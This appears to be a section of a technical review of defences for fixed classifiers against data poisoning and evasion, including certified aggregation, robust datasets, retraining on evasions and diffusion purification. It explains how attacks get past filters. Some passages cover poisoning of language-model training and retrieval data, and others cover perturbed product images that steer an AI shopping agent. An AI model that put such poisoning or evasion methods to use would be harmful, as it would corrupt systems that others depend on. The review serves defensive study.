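Recent filters catch more poison, but an attack may need very little of what remains. *Clustering Unsupervised Representations as Defense against Poisoning Attacks on Speech Commands Classification* (2026) describes a filter that uses clustering, as Curie does, to protect a classifier of spoken commands. In most tests it removed over 98% of the poison and at most 8% of the clean data. But a few dozen poisoned recordings were enough to raise the attack's success rate sharply, and removing 99% of them still left 54. An owner should therefore ask how many poisoned examples remain after filtering and how many the attack needs.

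*Weaponizing Ground Truth* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes the most relevant new attack on malware detectors. Companies that train detectors often take their labels from antivirus programs, sometimes through VirusTotal, which runs a file through many of them at once. Antivirus programs often look for particular short sequences of bytes, while learned detectors use broader features of the file. An attacker can therefore change a few bytes of a malicious program so that antivirus programs label it harmless, while hardly changing the features the detector uses. The attacker submits the altered file and many slight variants, and waits for someone to train on them. The detector then learns to let the original program through. An attacker can also plant suspicious bytes in a harmless program so that detectors start to block it.

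Yang and colleagues took labels from 13 antivirus programs and trained eight kinds of detector. For each of 60 target programs, they added 100 poisoned files, or 0.06% of the training data. On average, the detectors misclassified 92% of the targets. Five filters, each removing the most suspicious 5% of both categories, lowered this only to between 82% and 87%.

The attack got past the filters without being tuned to any of them, because the poisoned files were valid programs that resembled ordinary training data. Only their labels were anomalous, and those came from the usual source. Tests on the real VirusTotal confirmed that an attacker can get harmless files labelled as malicious. When the aim was to get malware labelled as harmless, the altered files set off far fewer antivirus programs but didn't consistently evade all of them.

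Recent work on other kinds of model also reports attacks that get past defences. *Stealthy Poisoning Attacks Bypass Defenses in Regression Settings* (2026) describes an attack on models that predict a number. The attacker weighs damage against the risk of detection and gets past several defences without knowing which one is in use. *Phantom Transfer* (2026) reports that poison in the training data of language models can survive filtering and paraphrasing, and its tests include defenders who know exactly how the attack works and what it targets.

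Few studies have explicitly tested filters against adaptive attacks, in which the attacker knows the filter. *TraceGuard* (2026), a filter for collections of captioned images, did well against 19 attack set-ups, but the paper lists adaptive attacks as a remaining limit. *Through the Stealth Lens* (2025) tested an adaptive attack against a filter for documents that a language model looks up while answering. The attack succeeded up to 35% of the time, but took about a thousand times as much computation as the baseline and required access to the model's internals. This suggests that a filter can be useful even if a determined attacker can beat it, because it makes the attack harder. The result is weaker evidence about filtering training data, where Koh and colleagues' attack took less than a minute.

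### Guarantees from separate training sets

A certified defence comes with a proof that no attack below a stated size can change a particular answer. Levine and Feizi (2020) get such a proof in *Deep Partition Aggregation* by splitting the training data into k groups. A fixed formula assigns each example to a group based only on the example's content. The owner trains one classifier on each group, and the k classifiers vote on every new input.

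Each poisoned example lands in one group, so it can corrupt only one vote. Suppose that 101 spam filters vote on a message, and 81 call it spam while 20 call it legitimate. An attacker who adds 30 poisoned messages can switch at most 30 votes, which leaves 51 against 50, and the message is still spam. In general, the answer is safe against

⌊(votes for the winner − votes for the runner-up)/2⌋

added or removed examples, minus a small correction for how the system breaks ties. Altering an existing example counts as two changes, because it removes one example and adds another.

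The difficulty is that each classifier learns from only 1/k of the data. Levine and Feizi report how much poison their method provably withstands on at least half of the test images:

| Data | Classifiers (k) | Accuracy without attack | Poisoned examples withstood |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MNIST, 60,000 digits | 1,200 | 95.85% | 448 |
| MNIST, 60,000 digits | 3,000 | 93.36% | 509 |
| CIFAR-10, 50,000 photographs | 50 | 70.16% | 9 |
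| CIFAR-10, 50,000 photographs | 250 | 55.65% | 5 |
| Road signs, 39,209 photographs | 50 | 89.20% | 20 |

On CIFAR-10, the guarantee covers poisoning of less than 0.02% of the training data. Using more classifiers weakened the guarantee, because each one became too inaccurate to win by a large margin.

With k classifiers, the guarantee can withstand at most k/2 poisoned emails, so protecting against the 124 in the Enron attack would take about 250 classifiers. Each would learn from only about 17 emails, and the guarantee would cover only messages on which nearly all the classifiers agreed. Splitting the data suits owners with a lot of data and an easy classification task.

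Yang and colleagues tested this defence against the antivirus attack with only five groups, and the attack still succeeded 86% of the time. Five votes can guarantee an answer against at most two poisoned files, and the attacker added 100 for each target. The result is therefore consistent with the proof, which doesn't cover an attack of that size.

The method leaves the learning algorithm unchanged, so some owners of fixed learners can use it. Training must be deterministic, meaning that the same data always produce the same model. This is straightforward for a standard SVM, but for a neural network the owner has to fix the random seed and the order of the examples. The owner also has to run k copies of the learner and count their votes. A company that bought a filter as a sealed product may be unable to make training deterministic or combine the copies' votes, or may have to pay for k licences.

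With k copies, each as large as the original, predictions take about k times as much computation. Wang and Feizi (2023), in *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks*, reduced this computation by making each copy smaller. With 16 small networks, training took 2.9 hours instead of 5.3, while classifying 50,000 images took six to eight times as long as with one large network. However, the owner of a fixed learner may be unable to shrink the network, because doing so changes the model's design. A variant by Levine and Feizi withstands 392 changed labels on CIFAR-10 with 89% accuracy, but the same restriction rules it out because it needs a learner that can also use unlabelled data.

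Later methods improve the guarantee somewhat. *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) does so by reusing each example in several classifiers according to a fixed pattern. If the conjecture in *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) is true, splitting the data is already within a constant factor of the best possible defence, provided that the base learner is the one that needs the least data. An owner with a fixed learner can't choose one to meet that condition.

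Temporal Aggregation, a variant that Wang and Feizi describe, fits periodic retraining particularly well. It trains each classifier on data from a different period and combines their votes. An attacker who starts too late or stops too soon can't corrupt enough votes to change the answer. An owner who trains every new version on a fresh buffer could keep the old versions as voters. However, the older versions wouldn't have been trained on recent spam, so they might outvote the newer ones on the messages that prompted the retraining.

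### Signed data and returning to earlier data

The owner can also control where the training data come from. A digital signature is a code that a person or device computes from a file with a secret key. Anyone with the matching public key can check who signed the file and whether it has been altered since. A company could have its fraud investigators sign every transaction they label, and train only on records with valid signatures. If an intruder changed labels in the database, the signatures would no longer match, and the company would exclude those records.

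A signature doesn't show that a label is correct. A spammer's message did arrive in the inbox, and a customer who falsely marks it as legitimate may have a genuine account. In the antivirus attack, the labels did come from the antivirus programs, so signing them would have made no difference. Signatures are more useful for tracing each example to its source, which lets the owner limit how much any one source contributes and, after an attack, remove everything that came from it. Yang and colleagues recommend recording where each file came from and separating public submissions from trusted collections. They also suggest limiting the number of near-identical files and checking doubtful labels by other means, such as running the program in isolation.

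An owner could go further and train only on data that its own staff have checked. Koh and colleagues point out that enough trusted data would solve the problem, but collecting it can be expensive or impossible. When they wrote, it was an open question whether a small trusted set was enough to screen the rest of the data. RONI depends on such a set for its quiz, so an attacker who corrupts the quiz can also corrupt RONI's decisions.

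If poisoned data does get in, the owner can reinstall the last good model, find the poisoned data, and retrain on what remains, all without changing the learner. This requires keeping dated copies of both the buffers and the models trained on them. But a spam filter restored to a version from three months ago loses what it learned from the spam since then, so a misspelling like "che4p" may get past it again until the retraining is finished.

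The owner also needs to know when the attack began. Koh and colleagues describe an older method that assumes attacks are confined to short periods, so that data from an attacked period look different from the rest. An attacker who adds a little poison to every buffer would leave no such period, and might have started before the oldest copy was made.

The owner may not notice that anything is wrong. In the antivirus attack, the poisoned detectors scored almost the same as clean ones on ordinary test files, with an average drop of at most 0.15 points on a combined measure of detection and false alarms. Monitoring overall accuracy would not have revealed the attack. Comparing each new model with the previous one on a fixed set of known malware, which is also how one would find negative flips, could reveal it, but only if the set happened to include one of the attacker's targets.

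## Can the training data be changed so that ordinary training resists evasion?

The owner of a fixed learner can also try to change the good training examples so that ordinary training produces a classifier that is hard to evade. Rewriting the whole training set has mostly failed against strong attacks. Adding examples of successful evasions has worked well on spam and malicious PDF files, at least against the kind of attack that produced the examples. Both methods require retraining, so they can't help a frozen model.

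The two-word spam filter shows why rewriting the training data might work. Its count of office words helps tell spam from office mail, but a spammer can add as many of these words as they like. Suppose the operator edits the training data so that every message, spam or legitimate, contains exactly one office word. The count then no longer helps separate the two categories, so the SVM gives it no weight, and padding spam with office words stops working. However, the filter also blocks more office mail that mentions prices, and spammers can still evade it by misspelling "cheap".

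### Rebuilding a dataset from a robust model

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, applied this idea to images. They call a feature f useful if it correlates with the label y (+1 or −1), so that

E[y·f(x)] ≥ ρ for some ρ > 0,

and robustly useful if it still does after an attacker has made the worst permitted change δ:

E[min over permitted δ of y·f(x + δ)] ≥ γ for some γ > 0.

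Ordinary training teaches a classifier to use any pattern that predicts the label, including patterns too faint for people to see. An attacker can reverse those patterns with changes that are just as faint.

Nobody has a list of the non-robust features in a photograph, so nobody can set them to a constant as the spam operator did. Ilyas and colleagues used a robust model as a guide instead:

1. They trained a model with adversarial training. Let g(x) be the numbers in its last layer before the output, which are the features it uses to decide.
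2. For each training image x, they picked a random starting image, regardless of its category.
3. They adjusted the starting image by gradient descent to make ‖g(x_r) − g(x)‖ as small as possible, where x_r is the adjusted image.
4. They gave x_r the label of x and trained a new classifier on all the adjusted images in the ordinary way.

If x shows a ship and the starting image shows a frog, x_r has the features that the robust model uses to recognise the ship. Anything else is left over from the frog. The starting images are chosen at random, so these leftovers don't predict the label, and ordinary training shouldn't teach a classifier to use them.

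The new classifier did well on both normal and attacked test images. When Ilyas and colleagues used an ordinary model as the guide instead of a robust one, the resulting classifier had almost no robustness. The data rebuilt with the robust guide also worked for networks of a different design from the guide. This would suit the owner of a fixed learner, since somebody else could train the robust model and the owner would only need the data.

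### Optimising the data directly

Tsilivis, Su and Kempe (2022), in *Can we achieve robustness from data alone?*, tried to find the best training data without a robust model to guide them. Adversarial training looks for the model parameters θ that do best under attack. They looked for the dataset D that does best:

min over D of E[ max over permitted δ of L(f_D(x + δ), y) ],

where f_D is the classifier that ordinary training produces from D. The inner level finds the attacker's worst change to each input, and the outer level edits the training data to reduce the damage.

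The outer level is difficult because one has to know how changing a pixel in a training image will affect the trained classifier. With most learners, that would mean retraining after every edit. Kernel regression avoids this, because its predictions follow from the training data by a formula:

f_D(x) = K(x, X)ᵀ K(X, X)⁻¹ Y.

X holds the training images, Y holds their labels, and K measures how similar two images are. Tsilivis and colleagues chose the neural tangent kernel as K. With this choice, the formula describes an infinitely wide neural network after ordinary training. They hoped that data optimised for this idealised network would also work for real networks.

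The adv-KIP algorithm starts with a sample of the training set, for example 40,000 images. In each round it draws another batch of training images, attacks them with PGD, and slightly adjusts the sample's pixels and labels so that the kernel classifier makes fewer errors on the attacked batch. It stops when accuracy under attack no longer improves on images held back for checking.

The results looked excellent until Tsilivis and colleagues ran AutoAttack. These are the percentages of CIFAR-10 test images that two networks classified correctly when the attacker could change each colour value by up to 8 on a scale of 0 to 255 (a limit of 8/255):

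| Network | Training | No attack | PGD | AutoAttack |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Simple network | Ordinary, on adv-KIP data | 72.1 | 67.0 | 0.0 |
| Simple network | Ordinary, on data rebuilt as in 2019 | 59.2 | 52.9 | 0.0 |
| Simple network | Adversarial | 58.1 | 31.5 | 26.2 |
| VGG11 | Ordinary, on adv-KIP data | 74.9 | 53.2 | 0.3 |
| VGG11 | Ordinary, on data rebuilt as in 2019 | 61.6 | 34.6 | 0.4 |
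| VGG11 | Adversarial | 69.7 | 24.9 | 24.1 |

Networks given ordinary training on adv-KIP data were about twice as robust to PGD as adversarially trained networks, and more accurate on normal images. But AutoAttack eliminated that robustness, while the adversarially trained networks did only slightly worse than under PGD. On MNIST, accuracy with adv-KIP data fell from 97% under PGD to 0% under AutoAttack, where adversarially trained networks kept 89%.

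The 2019 method failed in the same way. Tsilivis and colleagues tested both their own version of its dataset and the one Ilyas and colleagues had published. Even with the perturbation limit halved to 4/255, no network trained on either dataset or on adv-KIP data kept more than about 6% accuracy under AutoAttack.

### How a classifier can hide its weaknesses from PGD

PGD failed because of gradient masking, in which the gradient that guides an attack vanishes although the adversarial examples are still there. Suppose a classifier chooses between two categories, and the correct one leads by a gap of m. The usual training loss is log(1 + e⁻ᵐ), and its slope has a size of

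1/(1 + eᵐ).

This is 0.12 for a gap of 2 and about 0.00005 for a gap of 10. Above a gap of about 100, standard 32-bit arithmetic rounds it to zero. PGD uses only the sign of the slope, so even a tiny slope can guide it, but a slope of exactly zero gives it no direction, even though there may still be a misclassified image well within the limit.

This matches what Tsilivis and colleagues saw during training. On the rewritten datasets, the loss and its slope shrank towards zero for test images the network classified correctly and grew for those it misclassified. By the end, the network had almost complete confidence in nearly every answer, including the wrong ones. Under adversarial training, the loss fell for both groups, and the network was less confident than its accuracy warranted.

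Separate results for the four attacks in AutoAttack support this explanation. The simple network trained on adv-KIP data kept 66% accuracy against the version of PGD that uses the usual loss. It kept 0% against the version whose loss divides the gap between scores by their spread, which stops large scores from flattening the slope. Square Attack, which only sends queries and uses no gradients, reduced accuracy to 0.03%. An owner can make the same comparison when testing a model. If an attack that only sends queries does much better than one that uses the model's weights, the one that uses the weights is probably broken.

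Gradient masking was already familiar from defences that add randomness or non-differentiable steps to a model, but here it came from the training data alone. Because adv-KIP uses PGD in its inner level, data that merely disable PGD score as well as data that make a classifier robust. That alone doesn't seem to explain the masking, since adversarial training also uses PGD and doesn't collapse under AutoAttack. Tsilivis and colleagues leave the reason for this difference open.

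### Robust datasets since then

*Towards Robust Dataset Learning* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2022) reports better results under AutoAttack, but with smaller perturbation limits. Its method uses a real neural network instead of a kernel. It repeatedly updates the network on the current dataset, perturbs the original images to fool the network, and edits the dataset to reduce the resulting loss. Fully training the network after every edit would take too long, so the method approximates this with a single training step.

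They also prove that the idea works in a simple case. The data have one strong feature, which matches the label with probability p (for example 97%), and many weak ones that an attacker can easily reverse. A linear SVM trained on these data is over 99% accurate without an attack but less than 0.2% accurate under one. Setting every weak feature to a constant, as the spam operator did with office words, gives the best training set for resisting attacks. An SVM trained on that set ignores the weak features and is right with probability p, with or without an attack.

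A photograph doesn't separate so neatly. On CIFAR-10, with a network called ResNet-18, AutoAttack gave these results:

| Training data | No attack | Limit 2/255 | Limit 4/255 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original | 93.2% | 6.3% | 0.02% |
| Published 2019 dataset | 78–79% | 36.4% | 14.6% |
| Robust dataset | 86–87% | 54.7% | 26.8% |

The robust dataset improved on the original data, but doubling the limit halved the robust accuracy, and Wu and colleagues report no results at 8/255. They chose not to compare their method with adversarial training because they aimed to save time. Tsilivis and colleagues found that an adversarially trained ResNet20, a similar network, kept 35% robust accuracy at 8/255. The robust dataset therefore gave less protection at 4/255 than adversarial training gave at 8/255, though the two papers trained their networks differently.

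Wu and colleagues started from a classifier that had already learned from ordinary data and briefly trained it further on the published 2019 dataset. Tsilivis and colleagues trained from scratch, in most cases for 2,000 passes through the data. This difference may explain why the dataset gave 14.6% at 4/255 in Wu and colleagues' tests but less than 5% in those of Tsilivis and colleagues. The same data can evidently give different levels of protection, so the owner of a fixed learner has to test the data with its own learner and training schedule.

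Most recent work combines robustness with dataset distillation, which compresses a large training set into a small artificial one. The survey *The Evolution of Dataset Distillation* (2025) calls adversarial robustness relatively underexplored in this field. *Robust Dataset Distillation by Matching Adversarial Trajectories* (2025) describes a way to build the small dataset so that ordinary training on it follows the course that adversarial training took on the full one. The paper reports improved robustness but calls the work an exploratory step.

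Stronger tests in 2026 were not encouraging. In *Mind Your Margin and Boundary*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) distilled CIFAR-10 to 50 images per category, giving extra weight to the images closest to being misclassified. A network trained on the result was 64.7% accurate without an attack. AutoAttack lowered this to 22.5% at 2/255 and 3.6% at 4/255. With D4M, an existing method that aims only to compress the data, accuracy was 21.8% at 2/255, so designing for robustness gained less than one percentage point. At 8/255, PGD alone lowered accuracy to 2.6%.

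### Adding successful evasions to the training set

Li, Vorobeychik and Chen (2016), in *A General Retraining Framework for Scalable Adversarial Classification*, leave the original data as they are and add to them. Their method, RAD, works with any learning algorithm:

1. Train the classifier on the current data.
2. Attack it with every malicious example in the original training set.
3. Add each new successful evasion to the data, labelled as malicious.
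4. Repeat until the attack finds nothing new.

In the two-word filter, the spammer could get the message with four sales words and one office word through by adding five office words. RAD adds the altered message to the training data, labeled as spam, and the retrained SVM relies less on office words. But RAD can't help if the spammer instead misspells three of the four sales words, because the message then has one sales word and one office word, the same counts as plenty of legitimate mail. The SVM must either let this message through or block the legitimate mail too.

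RAD resembles adversarial training, but it treats the learner as a sealed unit and only changes what goes into it. It also comes with a guarantee. When the loop ends,

lowest possible loss under attack ≤ final classifier's loss under attack ≤ final training loss.

This holds because the loop ends only when the attack produces no new examples. The training set then contains the attacker's best response to the final classifier for every malicious example, so the training loss includes the loss from those responses. If the training loss is low, the loss under attack must be low too.

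The guarantee covers the training examples, not future spam, and it assumes that the attack always finds the best evasion. Finding it is feasible for a linear classifier with continuous features but can be computationally intractable for others. In those cases, RAD uses a search that improves one randomly chosen feature at a time and restarts from several points, which gives a weaker, probabilistic guarantee. The owner also loses the guarantee if they delete some of the added spam to restore the original balance between spam and legitimate mail.

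Li and colleagues tested RAD on the Enron emails with 2,000 word-frequency features. An ordinary linear SVM did badly against an attacker who could change features easily, but with RAD its accuracy stayed very high almost regardless of how easy the changes were, as did that of logistic regression and a neural network. The loop usually took 5 to 20 rounds. On unaltered MNIST digits, the retrained classifiers were never significantly worse than ordinary ones, and were sometimes better.

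They also used results from an experiment in which people edited ten spam and phishing emails to get them past an SVM filter. People were much less effective than the automated attack. When RAD used a model of how these people behaved, the filter became noticeably better at catching the emails they had written.

Most of the tests, however, used the same attack that had supplied the training examples. RAD held up when the defender misjudged how much the attacker loses by making changes. But the automated attack edits lists of word frequencies, and nobody checked whether a spammer could write a working sales pitch with those frequencies.

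### Features that an attacker has to keep

*Feature Conservation in Adversarial Classifier Evasion* (Tong, Li and colleagues, 2017) tested how much this matters for SL2013, an SVM that detects malicious PDF files from 6,087 yes-or-no features. Each feature records whether a file contains a certain structural path, such as an instruction to run JavaScript when the file opens.

They attacked the detector with EvadeML, a program that needs only the detector's scores. EvadeML deletes, inserts and swaps parts of a real malicious PDF and keeps the versions that the detector scores as most harmless. It opens each version in a sandbox (an isolated test computer) to check that the file still does its damage. For 84 of 100 test files, EvadeML found a working version that got past the detector.

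Tong and colleagues then compared several ways of retraining. The last column gives the area under the curve (AUC) when nobody is attacking, the chance that the detector scores a random malicious file above a random harmless one.

| Detector | Test files that EvadeML failed to disguise | AUC |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Original SL2013 | 16% | over 99.9% |
| Retrained on real PDFs from EvadeML | 96% | over 99.9% |
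| Retrained on altered feature lists | 60% | over 99% |
| Only 8 conserved features | 100% | just under 95% |
| Retrained on altered lists, conserved features kept | 87% | well over 99% |
| The same, plus artificial mixtures of malicious and harmless files | 94% | well over 99% |

Retraining on real evasions worked best overall. It needed only 40 malicious files and ten rounds, but those rounds took about six days on two servers because the program had to run each candidate file in the sandbox. Altering feature lists avoids the sandbox, but many of the altered lists described malware that would no longer work, so the detector learned to resist attacks that no attacker would use.

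Conserved features are those that an attacker can't change without breaking the malware. To find them, Tong and colleagues deleted each part of a malicious PDF in turn and ran the rest in the sandbox. If the file was still malicious, the attacker could do without that part. They then replaced each remaining part with one from a harmless file and tested again. They combined the results for 40 files and got eight features, mostly paths to JavaScript or to actions that run automatically.

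Statistics on the training data can't identify these features. Two of the structural paths in SL2013 always occurred together in the training files, so they predicted malware equally well, but EvadeML could delete only one of them without breaking the malware. When Tong and colleagues instead chose the eight most predictive features, EvadeML failed on only 20% of the test files.

A detector that uses only conserved features resists EvadeML almost by definition, since EvadeML can't remove them. But it detects less malware when the owner allows few false alarms, as most owners must. Keeping the conserved features fixed in the training data while altering the others gives most of the resistance without this loss.

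EvadeML ran a new attack on each retrained detector, so the attack adapted to each one. But all the tests used one attack program on one detector. An attacker with a different technique, such as an exploit that doesn't need JavaScript, might not need the eight features.

### What an owner can use

For a spam filter or malware detector with a fixed learner, adding real evasions to the training data is the best-supported option. It requires no access to the learner's internals, and EvadeML needs only the detector's scores, so this option could suit a company that bought its detector from a vendor and is allowed to retrain it. Such a company may be unable to add altered feature lists, because the product computes the features itself, but it can always add files. The company also needs a program that generates evasions and a way to check that they still work. A sandbox can do this for PDFs. For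 spam or fraud, someone may have to judge whether an altered message still sells or a transaction still makes money. The owner has to repeat the work when attackers find a new technique.

Using only conserved features takes less work once the owner has found them, but it may require more than a change to the training data. A linear SVM gives no weight to a feature that is constant during training. SL2013, however, uses a curved boundary based on the distance between files, so a feature that was constant in training still affects the score if it varies later. The owner would therefore have to blank out the non-conserved features in every new file as well as in the training data.

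Robust datasets are harder to recommend. Wu and colleagues needed about two hours on one graphics processor to build one for CIFAR-10 and at most ten minutes to train on it, compared with more than a day for adversarial training. This approach could be worthwhile for an image classifier if attackers can make only very small changes. When changes of up to 8/255 are allowed, no robust dataset has come close to the 19% to 35% accuracy that adversarial training kept in tests by Tsilivis and colleagues.

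## Can inputs be cleaned before they reach a frozen model?

The owner of a frozen model can clean each input before it reaches the model. Attacks such as PGD rely on small, precise changes, which compressing or redrawing an image may destroy. Cleaning that takes little compute works mainly against attackers who don't expect it. Cleaning with a generative model is harder to bypass, though better attacks have sharply reduced most of the robustness first reported. One method, denoised smoothing, has a provable guarantee, but the guarantee covers only very small changes and requires many model queries per input.

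Almost all of the evidence comes from images. Malware and fraud data are much harder to clean.

### Compression, fewer colours and random crops

The simplest cleaners save the image as a JPEG, reduce the number of colour levels, add a little random noise, or randomly crop and rescale it. They need no training and no access to the model, and they add almost no delay.

Suppose a cleaner reduces colour values from 256 levels to 8 by rounding each one down to a multiple of 32. If an attacker raises a value from 130 to 138, the cleaner turns both into 128 and the attack disappears. But an attacker who knows about the cleaner can look for values just below a multiple of 32. Raising one of these by 8, from 126 to 134, raises the cleaned value by 32, from 96 to 128.

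Rounding has no useful gradient, and random cropping gives a different one each time, so PGD needs two adjustments. Backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA) runs the real cleaner to get the model's output, but computes the gradient as if the cleaner were a simpler function, often one that leaves the input unchanged. Expectation over transformation (EOT) averages the gradient over many random runs. *Denoised Smoothing* (Salman, Sun and colleagues, 2020) lists early defences based on cropping, rescaling and reduced colour, all of which stronger attacks broke. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) suggests that BPDA works so well here because blurring and JPEG compression barely change an image, so an attacker loses little by ignoring them in the gradient.

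Lin, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification*, measured how much it matters whether the attacker knows about the defence. They protected an AI agent that looks at a shop's web page and picks one of five products, a task much like classification. The attacker could alter the photo of one wrong product, by up to 64 on the 0-to-255 colour scale, to make the agent choose it. JPEG compression at quality 60 lowered the agent's accuracy on ordinary pages by 3 points. On attacked pages, the agent still chose correctly 40% of the time if the attacker didn't know about the compression, and 8% of the time if they did. With random noise as the defence instead, the figures were 40% and 12%.

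Heavier compression protects better but damages ordinary images more. At quality 10, the agent lost 7.5 points on ordinary pages and was right on 68% of attacked ones. In this test too, the attacker didn't know about the compression.

Keeping the exact compression quality secret doesn't help much. In another test, the agent answered questions about text in photographs, and the attacker could change each colour value by up to 8. Compression at quality 20 kept accuracy at 67% against attacks that could survive qualities from 60 to 95. When Lin and colleagues added an attack prepared for qualities from 10 to 95, accuracy fell to 57%.

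### Autoencoders that protect any model

An autoencoder is a neural network that compresses an input and then rebuilds it. If trained on ordinary images, it should reproduce the picture without the attacker's changes. Early versions failed because attackers targeted the autoencoder and the classifier together as one model.

Vaishnavi, Eykholt and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Model-Agnostic Adversarial Defenses using Adversarially Trained Autoencoders*, trained the autoencoder against exactly this attack. They kept the classifier F frozen, put an autoencoder G with parameters φ in front of it, and solved

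min over φ of E[ max over permitted δ of L(F(G(x + δ)), y) ].

This is adversarial training that updates only the autoencoder. On CIFAR-10, it outperformed adversarial training of the classifier itself by an average of about 8% on ordinary images and 6% on attacked ones.

Training the autoencoder requires gradients through the classifier, which a company can compute if it holds the frozen model but not if it rents it. To protect classifiers that weren't used in training, Vaishnavi and colleagues also penalised differences between the rebuilt image and the original, so that the result would be a normal input for any model. This raised accuracy under PGD attacks by up to 85% on MNIST and 45% on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing, but it failed on CIFAR-10. A company that rents a face matcher therefore has little reason to expect a ready-made autoencoder to protect it.

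Vaishnavi and colleagues used gradient-based attacks such as PGD, so a suite like AutoAttack might give lower figures. They also acknowledge that adversarial training mainly protects against the kind of attack used in training. Because an autoencoder reconstructs every ordinary input, the maker of the chest X-ray software would probably need a new FDA submission to add one, as it would for the smoothing filter.

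### Diffusion purification

A diffusion model learns to remove random noise from images. Its usual job is to generate pictures, starting from pure noise. A purifier starts from the suspicious image instead and mixes in some noise:

x_t = √α · x + √(1 − α) · ε,

where ε is random noise and α falls from 1 towards 0 as the purifier adds more of it. The diffusion model then removes the noise, usually in many small steps. The noise should drown out the attacker's changes, and the model should redraw the image as an ordinary one. The best-known purifier of this kind is DiffPure, which Nie and colleagues published in 2022.

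The owner needs no access to the classifier, only a diffusion model trained on similar images. *TARO* (Wesego and Rooshenas, 2026) reports that DiffPure lowered accuracy on ordinary CIFAR-10 images from 94.8% to 91.4%. *DiffAttack* (2023) found that adding more noise during purification makes the classifier less accurate, while a purifier that adds little noise is easier to attack.

The accuracy lost to purification can also grow if the inputs change. *Diffusion or Non-Diffusion Adversarial Defenses* (2025) reports that diffusion purifiers lower accuracy on images that differ slightly from the training data, especially in colour. If a company installs new cameras, its purifier might reduce accuracy more than before, even though the classifier itself still works on the new images.

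Small text is another problem, because many purifiers first shrink the image to 256 × 256 pixels, the size their diffusion model works at. In the test on text in photographs, Lin and colleagues found that shrinking lowered the agent's accuracy by 36 points. Purifying the full-size image in overlapping tiles lowered it by 4 points, but the agent had to vote over 20 purified copies, each of which took 1.4 seconds on an H100, a fast data-centre processor. For the shop pages, a purifier with 200 denoising steps took 46 seconds per copy, and a four-step version gave about the same protection in one second.

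### What stronger attacks did to these defences

*Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses* (Croce, Gowal and colleagues, 2022) re-tested nine defences that do extra optimisation for each input, either to clean it or to adjust the model. All nine were weaker than their inventors had reported. Four made a robust model slightly less robust. One of these took 407 times as long as the model alone and lowered the model's robust accuracy from 59.4% to 58.4%.

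Even a modest gain over zero may be worth having for an undefended model. Of the four defences that protected models with little or no robustness of their own, three added less than six points. The exception was a generative purifier by Yoon and colleagues, closely related to DiffPure. Its reported robust accuracy was 69.7%, but the re-test measured 33.7%, and it multiplied computing time by 176.

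DiffPure went through the same process. Lee and Kim (2023), in *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification*, questioned whether the usual attacks were suitable for testing it, and *ADBM* (2024) also found earlier tests insufficient. Those tests had two main problems. Computing an exact gradient through dozens of denoising steps takes a great deal of memory, so researchers used approximations or faulty code. They also tended to purify the finished attack only once, although a purifier draws new noise every time.

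*DiffHammer* (Wang, Fu and colleagues, 2024) points out that testing each attacked image only once understates the risk if the attacker can resubmit it. Suppose an attacked image gets past the classifier one time in ten. A single test will usually record a successful defence, but an attacker who sends the same image ten times has a 65% chance of getting it through at least once (1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.65).

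Kassis, Hengartner and Yu (2024), in *DiffBreak*, corrected both the gradients and the counting. They tested DiffPure and GDMP, a similar purifier that uses the original image as a guide while it removes the noise. These are the shares of CIFAR-10 images that survived:

| Test | DiffPure | GDMP |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One purified copy, best earlier attack | 62.1% | 24.5% |
| One purified copy, corrected gradients | 48.1% | 19.5% |
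| Ten copies, attack wins if any one fails | 17.2% | 7.0% |
| Majority vote over ten copies | 39.5% | 16.8% |
| Majority vote over 128 copies, low-frequency attack | 3.1% | 0.4% |

Voting over several purified copies is clearly better than using one, and an owner can do it without changing the model. But the low-frequency attack defeated voting too. It changes broad areas of the image smoothly, so random noise doesn't hide the changes. It also replaces the usual 8/255 limit with a measure of how similar two images look to people, so the last row tests a different kind of attacker. The attack reduced DiffPure's accuracy to 0% on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 categories. On CIFAR-10, it reduced accuracy to 0.8% even with an adversarially trained classifier behind DiffPure, so replacing the classifier with a hardened one would not have helped.

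These attacks succeed because the purifier is a neural network that an attacker can mislead. Kassis and colleagues prove that an attack with correct gradients acts on the diffusion model, steering it to generate an image that the classifier gets wrong. Consistent with this, *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification* (2024) removed the randomness from purification and found that DiffPure and similar methods mostly make the attacker's best direction hard to find, and can do little to remove the attack itself.

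The largest correction was to MimicDiffusion, which draws a new image from pure noise and uses the input only as a guide. Its inventors had reported 92.7% robust accuracy. Kassis and colleagues found that standard software ignores the one path by which the input affects the result, so the original attack had no meaningful gradient to follow. After they fixed this, robust accuracy was 25.8% by majority vote, and 2.7% if a single failure among 128 copies counted. Some newer defences block the gradient on purpose, which is also gradient masking. *Gradient-Free Adversarial Purification with Diffusion Models* (2025) attributes part of its improvement to this.

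A purifier does increase the computation an attack needs. *Keep It Real* (2025) reports an attack on a diffusion purifier that used only nine steps, starting with 64 images that the system classified correctly. The attack cut accuracy on them to about 28%, but it took two days on two A100 data-centre processors. That might deter a spammer, but it would be a small expense for someone trying to get one valuable image past a face matcher.

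### The newest purifiers

Lin and colleagues also tested purifiers against an attacker with full knowledge of them. The four-step purifier lowered the agent's accuracy on ordinary shop pages by 3 points. On attacked pages, the agent chose correctly 87.5% of the time when the attacker didn't know about the purifier and 57.5% when they did. A version with more noise lowered accuracy on ordinary pages by 5.3 points, but raised the figures for attacked pages to 89.2% and 80.8%. Both did far better than JPEG compression, which left the agent correct on 8% of pages against an informed attacker. However, the attack averaged over only two random draws at each step, and Lin and colleagues describe these figures as upper bounds.

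Some purifiers try to estimate how badly an input has been tampered with, so that they add more noise only where necessary. In tests, this didn't help. One such purifier kept 57% of pages, while a fixed amount of noise that did the same harm on ordinary pages kept 75%. The estimator failed to distinguish a smooth, visible change to a product photo from normal content.

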